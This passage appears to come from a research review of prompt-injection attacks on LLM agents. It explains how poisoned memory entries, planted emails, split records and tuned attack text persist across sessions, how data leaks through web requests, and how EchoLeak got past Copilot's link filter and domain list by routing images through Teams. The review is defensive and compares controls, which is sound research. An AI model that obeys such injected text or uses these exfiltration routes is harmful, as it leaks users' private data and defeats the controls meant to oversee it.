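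Even when the memory stored text word for word, MINJA succeeded only 27 per cent of the time, far below its original average. A single poisoned entry had to compete with 2,000 others, and Wang and colleagues had not tuned MINJA's text for retrieval. This fits what Sunil and colleagues found with six records.

All the success rates in the table apply only when the later question contains the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that a user might include it unknowingly by asking about a document where the attacker has hidden it, but they don't estimate how often this would happen.

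### Poisoning by email

In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) criticise earlier studies for giving attackers unrealistic access. AgentPoison needs access to the memory store. MINJA needs access to the agent, which they say would require the user's credentials. A third attack, Zombie Agents, uses web pages but needs the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple deduplication would prevent.

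The criticism of MINJA holds for a personal assistant with a private memory, but it is less convincing for the shared memory that Dong and colleagues assume. Wang and colleagues give the example of Claude Tag, an Anthropic agent for Slack that serves everyone in a channel and builds up context from it, so any member can influence what it remembers.

Torres and colleagues propose an attack, GhostWriter, in which the attacker only sends an email or a calendar invitation. For example, a message claims that a colleague's email address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to that colleague, the message goes to the attacker. Torres and colleagues tested 16 such scenarios with four language models on five memory systems, which they adapted to work as office assistants. Each memory already held a simulated working week of messages and meetings.

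The agents stored the attack text about 98 per cent of the time, and the attack then changed the agent's behaviour in about 60 per cent of runs. The only systems that ever failed to store it were Mem0 and ExpeL, the two that Torres and colleagues say transform the content before saving it.

The 98 per cent rate depends on how these agents handle email. An incoming message triggers the agent, which processes it and almost always writes a record of it to memory. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization* includes a re-run of GhostWriter in which the attack text was one of three items that a tool returned during a task. In that test, LangMem, LlamaIndex Memory and Mem0 preserved the attacker's aim in 34 to 54 per cent of cases. The gap can't be attributed to delivery alone, because the two studies also used different models and judged success differently. Even so, 98 per cent is clearly not a general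 rate for attack text that an agent reads.

Torres and colleagues also gave their agents a standard attack text from AgentDojo, which is written to make an agent obey at once. It almost always failed on three of the five systems. Those three would have seemed safe if tested with the AgentDojo text alone, although GhostWriter worked on them. The agents stored the AgentDojo text about as often as GhostWriter's, but later searches seldom retrieved it, so it rarely affected later sessions.

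### Refusing to save

Most of the attack text lost so far was lost by accident, because the memory systems were designed to save useful facts rather than to stop attacks. Some systems also screen text before saving it, and the results depend heavily on the attacker's wording.

PromptArmor, a defence that uses a language model to look for injected instructions, caught 84 per cent of the MPBench attacks that contained explicit signs of manipulation, such as commands to save something, and 42.5 per cent of those that read like ordinary content. Torres and colleagues used PromptArmor with a different model and found a wider gap. It caught 85 per cent of their emails that gave orders and 6 per cent of those that made polite requests or stated false facts.

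The agent's own model can also refuse to save attack text. Wang and colleagues ran MemPoison on Hermes, an agent whose model both answers the user and decides what to save. With Claude Opus 4.6, Hermes stored the poisoned entry in 20 per cent of attempts. In their earlier tests, where Opus 4.6 only answered questions and separate memory software decided what to save, the entry was stored in 92 per cent of attempts. With each of the six other models, Hermes stored the entry at least 83 per cent of the time, so Hermes itself isn't unusually hard to poison.

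Wang and colleagues conclude that safety training may protect a model better when it decides what to save than when it uses what it has retrieved. The evidence is limited, because the poisoned entry on Hermes was a harmful medical recommendation, which a careful model might recognise more easily than a changed email address. They also don't report how often Opus saved harmless preferences, so Opus may save less of everything. Still, a tester who pasted the entry into Opus's context as a retrieved memory would skip the stage where most of these attacks failed.

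A stricter rule about what to save can keep some attacks out of memory. Torres and colleagues designed one in which a model scores each candidate entry on seven criteria, including who sent it and whether it could change the agent's behaviour. With three of their four models, the share of attacks that got into memory fell to an average of 15 per cent. With the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, it was still 77 per cent. The attackers did not know about the rule and had not adapted to it.

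Sunil and colleagues tried a similar defence that gives each candidate entry a trust score from 0 to 1. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, it rejected all 23 candidates, which kept attacks out but left the memory empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates, 54 of which were malicious. All 54 received the highest score, so a second filter, which removes low-scoring entries when the agent searches its memory, would also have let them through.

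## What stored attack text does in later sessions

Attack text in an agent's memory can affect tasks the attacker knew nothing about, long after the email or web page that carried it is gone. In *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set three conditions for a prompt injection that crosses sessions, corresponding to storage, selection and compliance. But many tasks can follow after the text is stored once, and whether the text is selected and the agent complies with it can differ for each task.

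### How MemoryDojo follows one attack text

Yang and colleagues built MemoryDojo to measure what stored attack text does in later sessions. They joined tasks from AgentDojo's simulated office, travel agency, bank and Slack workspace into 155 trajectories, which are sequences of sessions with one task each. In 93 trajectories, all the tasks come from the same setting. Another 31 mix the four settings, and the last 31 run the same mixed sequences after a long history of harmless conversations. Each session begins by retrieving from memory and ends by updating it.

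The tester adds the attack text to only one tool result, normally in the first session, and everything after that is ordinary work. The attacker's goal is a $10 transfer to a particular account in the bank setting and a recommendation for a particular hotel in the travel agency setting. The main agent runs on GPT-5.6-Luna, an OpenAI model.

| Measure | Share of | In which |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | Runs | The store holds some trace of the attack text after the poisoned session |
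| Immediate success | Runs | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in the session where the text first appears |
| Retrieval | Later sessions | The retrieved memories contain some trace of the attack text |
| Success given retrieval | Later sessions with such a trace | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
| Later-task reach | Later sessions | The agent carries out the attacker's goal |
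| Trajectory-level reach | Runs | The agent carries out the attacker's goal in at least one later session |

In the last two measures, "reach" means that the attack changed what the agent did, not just that the text arrived in its context.

### The same model with five memory systems

The next table gives results in per cent for the 93 single-setting trajectories, with attack text that nobody had tuned for memory.

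| Memory system | Insertion | Retrieval | Success given retrieval | Later-task reach | Trajectory-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 98.92 | 89.84 | 23.39 | 21.02 | 45.70 |
| Graphiti | 98.39 | 33.43 | 23.21 | 7.76 | 24.73 |
| Letta | 98.92 | 64.88 | 23.59 | 15.30 | 16.67 |
| Mem0 | 60.75 | 56.70 | 13.93 | 7.90 | 14.52 |
| Memora | 97.85 | 86.18 | 23.65 | 20.38 | 38.71 |

Take Graphiti, which stores a graph of entities and the relations between them. The 93 trajectories contain 802 sessions, so 709 come after the first. Graphiti returned some trace of the attack text in 33.43 per cent of these, or about 237. The agent carried out the attacker's goal in 23.21 per cent of the 237, or about 55, which is 7.76 per cent of all later tasks:

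0.3343 × 0.2321 = 0.0776

The insertion rate doesn't appear in this product because the retrieval rate already includes runs in which the system stored nothing.

Replacing only the memory system, from Graphiti to A-MEM, which keeps linked notes, almost tripled the share of later tasks that the attack affected, to 21.02 per cent. Both systems stored the attack text about equally often, and the agent obeyed it about equally often once the system had retrieved it. The attack affected more tasks because A-MEM retrieved the text more often, in 89.84 per cent of later sessions.

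In four of the five systems, the attack succeeded in 23.2 to 23.7 per cent of the cases where the agent retrieved the stored text. Those four agents would have appeared about equally exposed in a test that measured only compliance.

Yang and colleagues trace the difference to what each system returns. A-MEM searches notes that can retain much of a session's text. Graphiti also stores the full text of each session, but its search returns only short facts about relations. In one bank run they inspected, Graphiti had stored the attack text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Memora can retrieve a harmless fact, follow a link to its source session, and add that whole session to the context, including any attack text. The systems also return different amounts of material, so the study compares complete products as configured and does not isolate the effect of how each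 one organises memory.

The attack affected more trajectories in Graphiti than in Letta, but only half as many tasks. On average, each affected trajectory included about seven affected tasks in Letta and between two and three in Graphiti. Letta supplies a block of core memory in every session, whatever the task, so attack text that gets into this block can reappear repeatedly.

### Resisting the text the first time

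Immediate success is the measure closest to an ordinary AgentDojo test. With the untuned text, it was 21 to 25 per cent, which was higher than later-task reach in all five systems. A tester who looked only at the first session would have overestimated the risk to any single later task.

That changed when Yang and colleagues tailored the attack text to each memory system. They had another model revise the text using practice runs in a separate simulated environment, and kept the version that affected the most later tasks. The table shows the results as percentages.

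| Memory system | Immediate success, untuned | Immediate success, tuned | Success given retrieval, tuned | Later-task reach, tuned | Trajectory-level reach, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 25.27 | 19.35 | 47.13 | 44.01 | 70.97 |
| Graphiti | 23.12 | 4.30 | 30.41 | 9.31 | 30.11 |
| Letta | 24.19 | 25.81 | 64.06 | 46.26 | 50.54 |
| Mem0 | 20.97 | 9.68 | 29.33 | 21.02 | 39.78 |
| Memora | 23.12 | 24.73 | 32.07 | 29.76 | 66.67 |

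With A-MEM, the tuned text succeeded immediately in 18 of 93 runs (19.35 per cent), but it affected 44.01 per cent of later tasks and 66 of the 93 runs. So in at least 48 runs, the agent did not carry out the attack when it first read the text but did so in a later session. With Graphiti, the text succeeded immediately in only four runs but later affected 28. Ending the test after the first session would have made the attack on Graphiti look almost harmless.

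Tuning the attack text hardly changed how often A-MEM stored and retrieved it, but doubled how often the attack succeeded once the text was retrieved. The tuned text also worked more than twice as often when it came from memory as when it came from a tool result. This may be because the agent receives memories together with the user's request and so treats them as the user's own wishes. But the memory system may also have reworded the text or returned several copies, and the experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

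Later-task reach pools all later tasks, so long trajectories count for more, and tasks in the same trajectory are not independent. Even so, the gap between 19 and 44 per cent is wide enough that chance is unlikely to explain it. The fall in immediate success on A-MEM, from 25 to 19 per cent, could easily be due to chance.

Immediate success can also overstate how often an attack works in later sessions. With GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, and the text tuned for Graphiti, the attack succeeded immediately in 50.54 per cent of runs. Graphiti returned some trace of the text in 38.08 per cent of later sessions, but the agent carried out the attack in only two of 709 tasks (0.28 per cent). The researchers had tuned the text on GPT-5.6-Luna, and they changed both the agent's model and the one inside the memory system, so the result can't be attributed to either model alone.

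### Persistence and propagation

Attack text can remain available in two ways. In persistence, the memory system retrieves an entry that it created or changed when it first stored the text. In propagation, the system later writes the text into a new entry or an existing one that had been harmless.

Suppose the assistant saves the supplier's instruction on Monday and obeys it on Tuesday by forwarding an invoice. The memory system may then read Tuesday's record and save forwarding as part of the normal procedure. On Wednesday, a search can return both the instruction and the procedure. MemoryDojo leaves retrieved memories out of the record it passes to the memory system, so the system can't copy Monday's entry from Tuesday's record into a new one. New entries must come from events in the session or from the system rewriting its older notes.

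Yang and colleagues group the sessions that retrieved attack text by whether it came from original entries, later entries or both. On A-MEM with untuned text, 60.28 per cent of these sessions retrieved only original entries, 8.01 per cent only later ones and 31.71 per cent both. With tuned text, the shares were 37.16, 13.29 and 49.55 per cent. Across the five systems, the average share with at least one later entry was about 28 per cent with untuned text and about 50 per cent with tuned text.

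One proposed explanation is that several matching memories make an instruction look like an established requirement, so the agent is more likely to follow it. This is plausible, but obedience could also cause the extra memories, because each time the agent obeys, it creates new material for the system to store. A stronger attack would then propagate more even if the extra entries had no effect on the agent.

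Propagation also makes an attack harder to clean up. If a company deleted Monday's entry a week later, Tuesday's might still be there. In the tuned A-MEM runs, about one in eight poisoned retrievals contained no original entry.

### Unrelated tasks and a memory with a past

In trajectories that mix settings, the agent's response to the attack text depended on the current task. Letta returned the text in 57.78 per cent of sessions when the task belonged to the setting the attacker was targeting, and in 54.96 per cent when it didn't. The agent then acted on it 65.87 per cent of the time when the settings matched and 11.59 per cent when they didn't. With Graphiti, the agent never carried out an attack during a task from another setting.

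All of these runs started with an empty memory. For the 31 trajectories with a history, Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 sessions of ordinary conversation, roughly 500 messages, on subjects such as which documentaries to watch. The fair comparison is with the same mixed trajectories without the history, so each cell gives the percentage without the history, then with it.

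| Memory system | Retrieval | Success given retrieval | Later-task reach | Trajectory-level reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 69.99 → 37.98 | 11.78 → 12.27 | 8.24 → 4.66 | 46.77 → 31.45 |
| Graphiti | 13.17 → 5.32 | 20.76 → 28.99 | 2.73 → 1.54 | 25.00 → 12.90 |
| Letta | 55.66 → 7.94 | 25.67 → 0 | 14.29 → 0 | 37.90 → 0 |
| Mem0 | 38.02 → 19.38 | 16.92 → 13.32 | 6.43 → 2.58 | 32.26 → 21.77 |
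| Memora | 74.42 → 44.18 | 11.34 → 12.03 | 8.44 → 5.32 | 60.48 → 45.16 |

Letta had the highest later-task reach of the five systems when it started from an empty memory. When it had a history, the attack affected no later tasks, although the store still held some trace of the attack text in 95.97 per cent of runs and the agent still obeyed it at once in 10.48 per cent. Yang and colleagues suggest that existing memories influence what Letta puts into its core block. Another of their experiments supports this, as delaying the tuned text until halfway through the single-setting trajectories reduced Letta's later-task reach from 46.26 to 6.65 per cent, while Mem0's rose from 21.02 to 25.00 per cent.

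With Memora, the attack affected 5.32 per cent of later tasks but 45.16 per cent of trajectories. The trajectory figure is higher because trajectories are long, averaging about 21 later tasks. Affected trajectories had between two and three successful attacks each. The trajectory figure is more relevant for an attacker who needs to succeed only once, for example with a single invoice.

With the chat history in memory, A-MEM and Memora retrieved the attack text about half as often, but when they did retrieve it, the attack succeeded at almost the same rate as without the history. Other entries compete with the attack text to be retrieved, as Chang and colleagues found in document collections. A history of chats about films may understate this competition, since a real office assistant's memory would contain many entries about invoices and suppliers. But the practice runs used to tune the attack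 text all began with an empty memory, and an attacker who expected a full one might do better. Letta's zero result comes from one history for each of 31 trajectories, repeated for four attacker goals, so it doesn't show that the system is immune.

### Later tasks that fit the stored instruction

Most of MemoryDojo's later tasks don't call for the action the attacker wants. For example, an agent asked to update an address has no reason to send anyone $10. Attack success rates are much higher in other benchmarks where the later tasks require the agent to make the decision the attacker is trying to influence.

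In *MemHarmBench*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested two agents, OpenClaw and Claude Code, each with GPT-5 and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one example, an imported note tells the agent to name a particular company as the recipient in future expense summaries. The testers then remove the note, start a new session and ask for an expense summary. When an agent had saved such a rule from outside content, it followed the rule in 59.38 to 76.39 per cent of later tasks, depending on the agent and model.

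These rates apply only after the agent has saved the rule, and the set-up makes saving likely. In the first task, the testers explicitly ask the agent to adopt a workflow convention, and they may ask once more if the first attempt fails. In the main test of OpenClaw, they also turned off memory search and restored selected memory files to the new workspace, so the result gives little evidence about whether a search would have found the rule.

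The later sessions were varied in two further experiments, both on Claude Code. Among runs that had saved the rule, adoption fell after four unrelated sessions from 70.0 to 60.0 per cent with GPT-5 and from 62.5 to 50.0 per cent with Gemini. When the later task had a different purpose from the one the rule was written for, the agents followed the attacker in only 5.0 and 2.5 per cent of all runs. Changing the task's purpose had a far larger effect than adding unrelated sessions, which is consistent with the gap between matching and unrelated tasks in MemoryDojo.

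A user might not notice that anything had gone wrong. Averaged over the four combinations of agent and model, the agent completed 55.71 per cent of the later tasks with the attacker's choice in the finished work and without doing anything visibly odd along the way.

Pulipaka and colleagues also report that once agents had retrieved a poisoned memory, they took the attacker's intended action in 60 to 89 per cent of tests, depending on the model. The researchers tested storage separately from the later stages because some models store very little. Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved the attacker's memory in only 15 of 200 cases that targeted the agent's actions, so a test that ran every stage together would have given few chances to observe what this model does with such a memory. When the researchers combined the stages, the attack succeeded in up to 66 per cent of tests where the later task was close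 to the attacker's goal.

### Harm that needs several records

Each attack described so far used a single stored text. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) also study attacks split over several memories. Their benchmark, *MemPoison*, is unrelated to the attack of the same name by Wang and colleagues. In one of its examples, the agent learns on one occasion that there are two deployment environments, on another that the new one responds faster, and on a third that the new one has a certain address. Each statement sounds ordinary. If the agent later retrieves all three while looking for the fastest environment, it may send the user's software to a server that the attacker controls.

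The benchmark has 1,227 cases of three kinds. The table gives the percentage of later answers that matched the attacker's target, averaged across ten language models, with no defence and with two simple defences.

| Kind of attack | Cases | No defence | Check each new record against existing memory | Rank less trusted sources lower in the search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmful record | 353 | 45.37 | 4.77 | 43.70 |
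| Several plausible records | 253 | 51.73 | 22.54 | 17.04 |
| One record that matters only in a certain situation | 621 | 76.72 | 27.80 | 71.79 |

The check on new records removes about nine tenths of the successful attacks that use one openly harmful record, but little more than half of those that use several. It examines each record as it arrives, without the others that a later search will return with it. A company that tested the check only with single harmful records would overestimate its protection. Ranking less trusted sources lower hardly affects attacks that depend on one record, but it cuts the success of attacks split across several records by two thirds, probably because these fail if the search misses any one of the records.

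The main obstacle for a split attack is getting all its records retrieved together. If a search returned each of three records 70 per cent of the time, independently, it would return all three only 34 per cent of the time. The benchmark's main tests supply only three memories for each question, so a three-part attack must fill all three places. With defences applied when records are written, 38.59 per cent of split attacks got all their records into the store but not all of them into the same context. When all the records were in the same context, they pushed the answer towards the attacker's target in 83.6 per cent of cases.

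To check that the records were the cause, Gao and colleagues removed them from the context and ran the same question again. In cases where every piece of a split attack had been present, the share of answers matching the attacker's target fell from 86.22 to 1.82 per cent. They also measured how far the pieces depend on each other. Let Δᵢ be the drop in the answer's match to the attacker's target, on a scale from 0 to 1, when they remove record i alone, and Δᵢⱼ the drop when they remove i and j together. Then

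Ω = Δᵢ + Δⱼ − Δᵢⱼ

If the two records contribute separately, Ω is zero. If each is useless without the other, removing either one has the same effect as removing both, so Δᵢ, Δⱼ and Ω all equal Δᵢⱼ. On average, Δᵢⱼ was 0.478 and Ω was 0.176, which puts Ω between these extremes. The records do work together, but a single record often contributes part of the harm by itself, as one containing the attacker's server address might.

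A test that pastes one text into the context can't represent an attack split across three stored statements. Pasting only the statement about response times would produce no harm, so the tester would record a safe result. Pasting all three would test whether the model combines them, but it would assume that the agent retrieves them together, which it often fails to do.

The benchmark makes several simplifications. When no defence is in use, it stores every record. The main tests rank memories by how many words they share with the question, and they score short written answers rather than actions. Reviewers also removed or repaired many split attacks whose pieces did not reliably work together, so the 51.73 per cent rate applies to well-made attacks.

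Two further experiments used real memory systems, Mem0 and MemGPT, the system from which Letta developed. Increasing the number of background records from 50 to 500 lowered the overall success rate by 11 to 25 percentage points, but it was still between 38.61 and 44.42 per cent. The zero result for Letta in MemoryDojo therefore does not hold across this family of systems. The results may differ because, in the later tasks, Gao and colleagues ask questions to which the poisoned records are directly relevant.

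The search method mattered even more for split attacks. With GPT-5 and 500 records in Mem0, these attacks succeeded 8.12 per cent of the time under vector search and 40.72 per cent under a mixture of vector and keyword search. The same mixture blocked the gradient-based attacks in *Semantic Chameleon*, but it helped split attacks, probably because their records are ordinary sentences that share words with the question.

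## From an obeyed instruction to actual harm

Suppose the mailbox assistant has read the supplier's email and written a command to forward the invoices. The command is only text. Other software has to interpret it, find the invoices, attach them and pass the message to a mail server, and the attack can fail at any of these steps. But software can also cause harm by acting on text that nobody thought of as a command, such as the address of an image.

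### Controls on what the model can do

The table lists five common controls and a way past each of them.

| Control | In the mailbox example | How an attack can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | The assistant has the employee's access rights, so it can't open invoices that she can't open | The attacker asks for something that she can open |
| Confirmation | The assistant prepares the message, but she has to press "send" | She approves without reading, or the data leaves by a route that needs no approval |
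| Output filter | A program removes outside links or account numbers from what the model writes | The model writes them in a form that the program doesn't recognise |
| Sandbox | Code that the model writes runs in a closed environment, away from her files | The environment needs network access for its normal work, and the code uses it |
| Network control | The company's network refuses connections to unapproved addresses | An approved service passes the data on |

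Microsoft (2025) divides its defences against indirect prompt injection into probabilistic and deterministic ones. A probabilistic defence makes an attack less likely to work. Examples are a system prompt that warns the model about outside text and a classifier that looks for injected instructions. A deterministic defence rules out a particular attack whatever the model writes, for instance by denying the model access to a file. Microsoft expects some injections to get past the probabilistic defences and tries to design its products so that those injections do not harm customers.

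Microsoft 365 Copilot, the AI assistant in the company's office software, uses most of the controls in the table. According to Microsoft's documentation, Copilot can open only what the user can open, can't run code outside a sandbox, and needs a person to start or approve any action that could send content out. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email but the user has to send it.

A deterministic defence covers only the routes its designers thought of. Microsoft lists four ways for an obedient model to leak data: an image the user's browser loads automatically, a link the user clicks, a tool call, and a covert channel. In a covert channel, the attacker learns something from a side effect, such as whether the agent called a tool. A confirmation step on outgoing email does not block the other routes.

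### Data that leaves behind a harmless answer

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often an agent they built leaked data through its web requests. In each run, the user asked the agent only to summarise a web page. The context already contained a secret, such as an API key (a password that one program uses with another). The software fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context, along with attack text telling the agent to send the secret to the attacker. A server standing in for the attacker's counted the requests it received.

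The agent ran on Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model. Lan and colleagues put the attack text in one of four parts of the page, served the page directly or through redirects, and asked for the secret either whole or in four pieces. They ran each combination 30 times, and a request reached the attacker in 423 of the 480 runs (88.1 per cent). No requests reached the attacker in 120 control runs with harmless pages.

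In 95 per cent of the 423 successful attacks, the agent's answer to the user looked harmless, so a tester who read only the answers would have missed about 400 of them. This problem comes from how the tester scores the run, not from testing the model on its own. InjecAgent and AgentDojo would avoid it because they check tool calls or their results.

Counting requests is also an imperfect measure of harm, because a request can arrive without the secret. When the attack text asked for the whole secret, a request arrived in 99 per cent of runs, and the first request contained sensitive data in 96.7 per cent. When it asked for four pieces, which makes each request look less suspicious, a request arrived in 77 per cent of runs, but the first contained sensitive data in only 26.3 per cent. Part of this fall reflects failed attacks, since no request arrived in 23 per cent of the split runs, though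 Lan and colleagues present it as a gain in stealth. They also report a lower leak rate for the first three requests together (15.8 per cent) than for the first alone, which is impossible under their own definition. They do not report how often all four pieces arrived, so the results for split secrets are hard to rely on.

The overall success rate comes from conditions that favour the attacker. The user asks about the malicious page, the secret is already in context, and the system prompt contains little besides the format for calling tools. Lan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also call their rates a lower bound because their attack texts were simple. Both points are fair. The conditions raise the rate and the simple texts lower it, so 88 per cent is neither a lower nor an upper bound for real deployments. Lan and colleagues also suggest that more capable models could be easier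 to attack because they follow instructions better, but the developers' tests described earlier suggest the opposite for recent models.

### Instructing the model or restricting the network

The more useful part of the study compares defences. Lan and colleagues ran one version of the attack 30 times against each defence. In this version, the attack text was in the body of the page and the secret was sent whole. The table gives percentages of runs.

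| Defence | Agent tried to send the request | Request reached the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Warning in the system prompt | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Tags marking outside text as untrusted | 100 | 100 |
| Warning and tags | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| List of approved domains | 100 | 0 |
| Block on suspicious addresses | 83.3 | 0 |
| Filter for words such as "password" | 23.3 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 | 0 |
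| All of the above | 0 | 0 |

With the list of approved domains in place, the agent obeyed the attacker in all 30 runs, but no data left the system. A test of the model alone would have counted every run as a failure. Zero successful attacks in 30 runs would normally be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 per cent. But the list blocks every address that is not on it, whatever the model writes, so how it works is better evidence than the count.

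The warning in the system prompt helped, but two thirds of the attacks still succeeded. Adding tags to the warning prevented only three more attacks in 30 runs, which could be chance, and tags alone had no effect. Microsoft uses a similar technique, Spotlighting, which in its simplest form puts markers around outside text and tells the model not to obey anything between them. The tags' failure on one small model is weak evidence that such markers would fail on larger ones. The result for the approved list depends much less on the model, because the list works even when the model always obeys the attack.

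The results for the two content filters are harder to interpret. The filters inspect a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't change how often the model attempts one. Yet the attempt rate fell from 100 per cent to 23.3 per cent with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model sometimes disguised the secret, which would explain why the word filter seldom reacted. But a disguised secret would have passed that filter and reached the attacker, and none did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings while the other filter was active, but a filter can affect what the model writes only if something in the model's context reveals it.

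Network controls also looked better in the study than they would against a determined attacker. The attacker's domain was obviously not one a company would approve, and the attacker's address contained "collect", one of the words that the block on suspicious addresses looks for. Lan and colleagues warn that a real attacker could send data through a legitimate site they had broken into or a trusted site that forwards requests elsewhere.

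They are also sceptical about asking the user to approve every web request, because this would remove much of the benefit of an agent and few users could tell whether a request described as a connection check was genuine. Microsoft accepts that confirmation makes a product less convenient but considers it very effective in some cases. The two views are compatible, because an employee can read an outgoing email and see that it is going to a stranger, but an agent may make dozens of web requests that mean nothing to her.

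Lan and colleagues propose labelling outside text as untrusted when it enters the system and carrying the label to any tool call the text influences. The software could then block the call or ask for approval, even if the data looked harmless. They did not test this. The hard part would be deciding which calls the outside text had influenced, since the model draws on everything in its context at once.

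### The same model inside an agent

The software around a model also affects whether the model complies. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared attacks on a bare model with attacks on the same model inside an agent. These attacks were jailbreaks, which try to make a model produce something it would normally refuse to, such as a persuasive article based on invented evidence. Text hidden in data, like the supplier's email, is a different problem. The email contains a request that the assistant would readily carry out for its own user, and the attack depends on the assistant mistaking who is asking, so a model that is good at refusing harmful requests could still forward the invoices.

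The researchers tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash on 50 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. GPT-OSS-20B refused 38 of the requests as originally worded, and Gemini refused 44. An attacking program then reworded each refused request over four rounds. Another model scored the replies, and only the highest score counted as a success.

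For the comparison, Wicaksono and colleagues built a sales-analysis assistant for online shops from six cooperating agents. Their monitoring tool, AgentSeer, divided a run of this system into single model calls and recorded the full context of each. There were 29 calls with GPT-OSS-20B and 27 with Gemini. In a companion paper on GPT-OSS-20B alone, also called *Mind the Gap* (2025), four user messages produced all 29 calls. The researchers could then insert an attack at any call, as a message from the user, the model or a tool.

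They ran two experiments at these steps. In the first, they reused the prompts that had worked on the bare model. In the second, they took the requests for which every attack on the bare model had failed and developed new attacks over five rounds, using the agent's full context.

| Test | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Bare model: refused requests that an attack got through | 39.5% (15 of 38) | 50.0% (22 of 44) |
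| Agent: successful prompts reused as a user message | 57% | 28% |
| Agent: new attacks on the remaining requests, at steps that call a tool | 46% | 24% |
| Agent: new attacks on the remaining requests, at other steps | 37% | 15% |

Attacks found on the bare model transferred only partly to the agent. Every reused prompt had worked at least once on the bare model, but inside the agent the prompts worked 57 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 28 per cent on Gemini. The agent may not be responsible for the whole drop, because replies vary from run to run and some of these prompts would probably have failed on a second try with the bare model. The researchers do not report retesting them on it.

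The bare-model test also missed attacks that worked in the agent. Wicaksono and colleagues call these vulnerabilities "agentic-only", which goes a little beyond the evidence. The attacks in the agent had five rounds instead of four, and the researchers repeated them at many different steps. Some of the same requests might have succeeded on the bare model with as many extra attempts. The comparison between steps within the agent is less open to this objection. Attacks worked more often at steps that call a tool, by 9 percentage points on both models. (The paper's summary gives this as "24-60% higher", which is the relative increase.)

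The tool call that hands a task from one agent to another was the most vulnerable. New attacks on it succeeded 67 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS-20B and 35 per cent on Gemini. Similarly, in Chang and colleagues' email experiment, GPT-4o ran the attacker's code far more often when several agents shared the work.

The choice of step mattered more than the choice of model. Reused prompts succeeded between 13 and 87 per cent of the time on GPT-OSS-20B, depending on where the researchers inserted them. A benchmark such as b3, which tests a few recorded moments, could therefore give very different results for the same agent if it used different moments. Prompts inserted as tool results never worked on Gemini, but they had been developed as user messages, so this is little evidence that Gemini would resist attack text written for a tool result.

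In a later version of the paper, for the ICLR 2026 conference, Wicaksono and colleagues used the step-by-step results to improve the agent's prompts. Averaged over all steps, the success rate of reused attacks on GPT-OSS-20B fell from 45.3 to 8.2 per cent, and that of new attacks from 43.0 to 8.0 per cent. With the improved prompts, the success rate of reused attacks on Gemini also fell, from 16.7 to 6.4 per cent. In all of these tests, an attack counted as successful if the model produced harmful output, whether or not that output would have done any damage.

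### EchoLeak: several failures at once

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much harm can depend on what happens after the model obeys an instruction. Aim Labs, a security research group now part of Cato Networks, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) gives the discoverers' account.

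Copilot's model would see the attacker's email only if a search of the user's mailbox returned it, so the researchers wrote the email to match many workplace subjects. The email also had to get past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions, and it did because the instructions read like a request to the human recipient.

The model then had to obey by picking out sensitive information from its context and writing it into a web address in its answer. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, an academic case study, note that Copilot couldn't send email on its own. The information could leave only if other software acted on the address. Ravia describes how the researchers tried several versions of the attack until one worked without the victim doing anything.

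| What the model's answer contained | What the surrounding software did | Did data leave? |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary outside link | Copilot's filter removed it | No |
| A link in a format that the filter didn't recognise | The link appeared on the user's screen | Only if she clicked it |
| An image in a similar format | The browser refused to load images from unapproved domains | No |
| An image requested through SharePoint, an approved Microsoft service | The service passed the request to the attacker's server | Only if she had accepted the attacker's invitation to a website |
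| An image requested through Teams, another approved service | The service passed the request on without an invitation | Yes |

The model does essentially the same thing in all five versions, so a tester who put the email straight into the model's context and looked for sensitive data in the address would score them about equally. Yet two of the versions leak nothing, two need the victim's cooperation, and the last needs only an ordinary question to Copilot. A tester who looked for dangerous tool calls would have found none, because the model only wrote an answer, and the leak happened when the browser displayed it.

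The link filter and the browser's list of approved domains are deterministic controls, and each applied its rule correctly. But the filter's rule missed some ways of writing a link, and the list included services that fetch outside pages on request. Confirmation made no difference, because a browser loads images without asking the user to confirm. Copilot's permissions also worked as designed. They limited the attacker to what the victim could read, which could include confidential email and files.

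GCVE (2025), a public database of vulnerabilities, lists EchoLeak under a long-established category of flaw, in which a program fails to make its output safe for the next program that uses it. Microsoft scored its severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5. Both gave the same subscore for how easy it was to exploit, but they differed on its impact, partly because Microsoft judged that the attack crossed from one component into resources controlled by another.

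Microsoft fixed the problem on its own servers in May 2025, before the public announcement in June. Reddy and Gujral report no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The discoverers showed that a deployed product was exploitable, but neither account gives a success rate, so we can't tell from them how often the attack would have worked on ordinary users.

Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, says that similar attacks have appeared in a dozen products. He attributes them to what he calls the "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to an attacker's text, and a way to send data out. All three depend on the model's connections to other systems. Removing any one of them would stop this kind of data theft, even if the model followed the attacker's instructions just as often.

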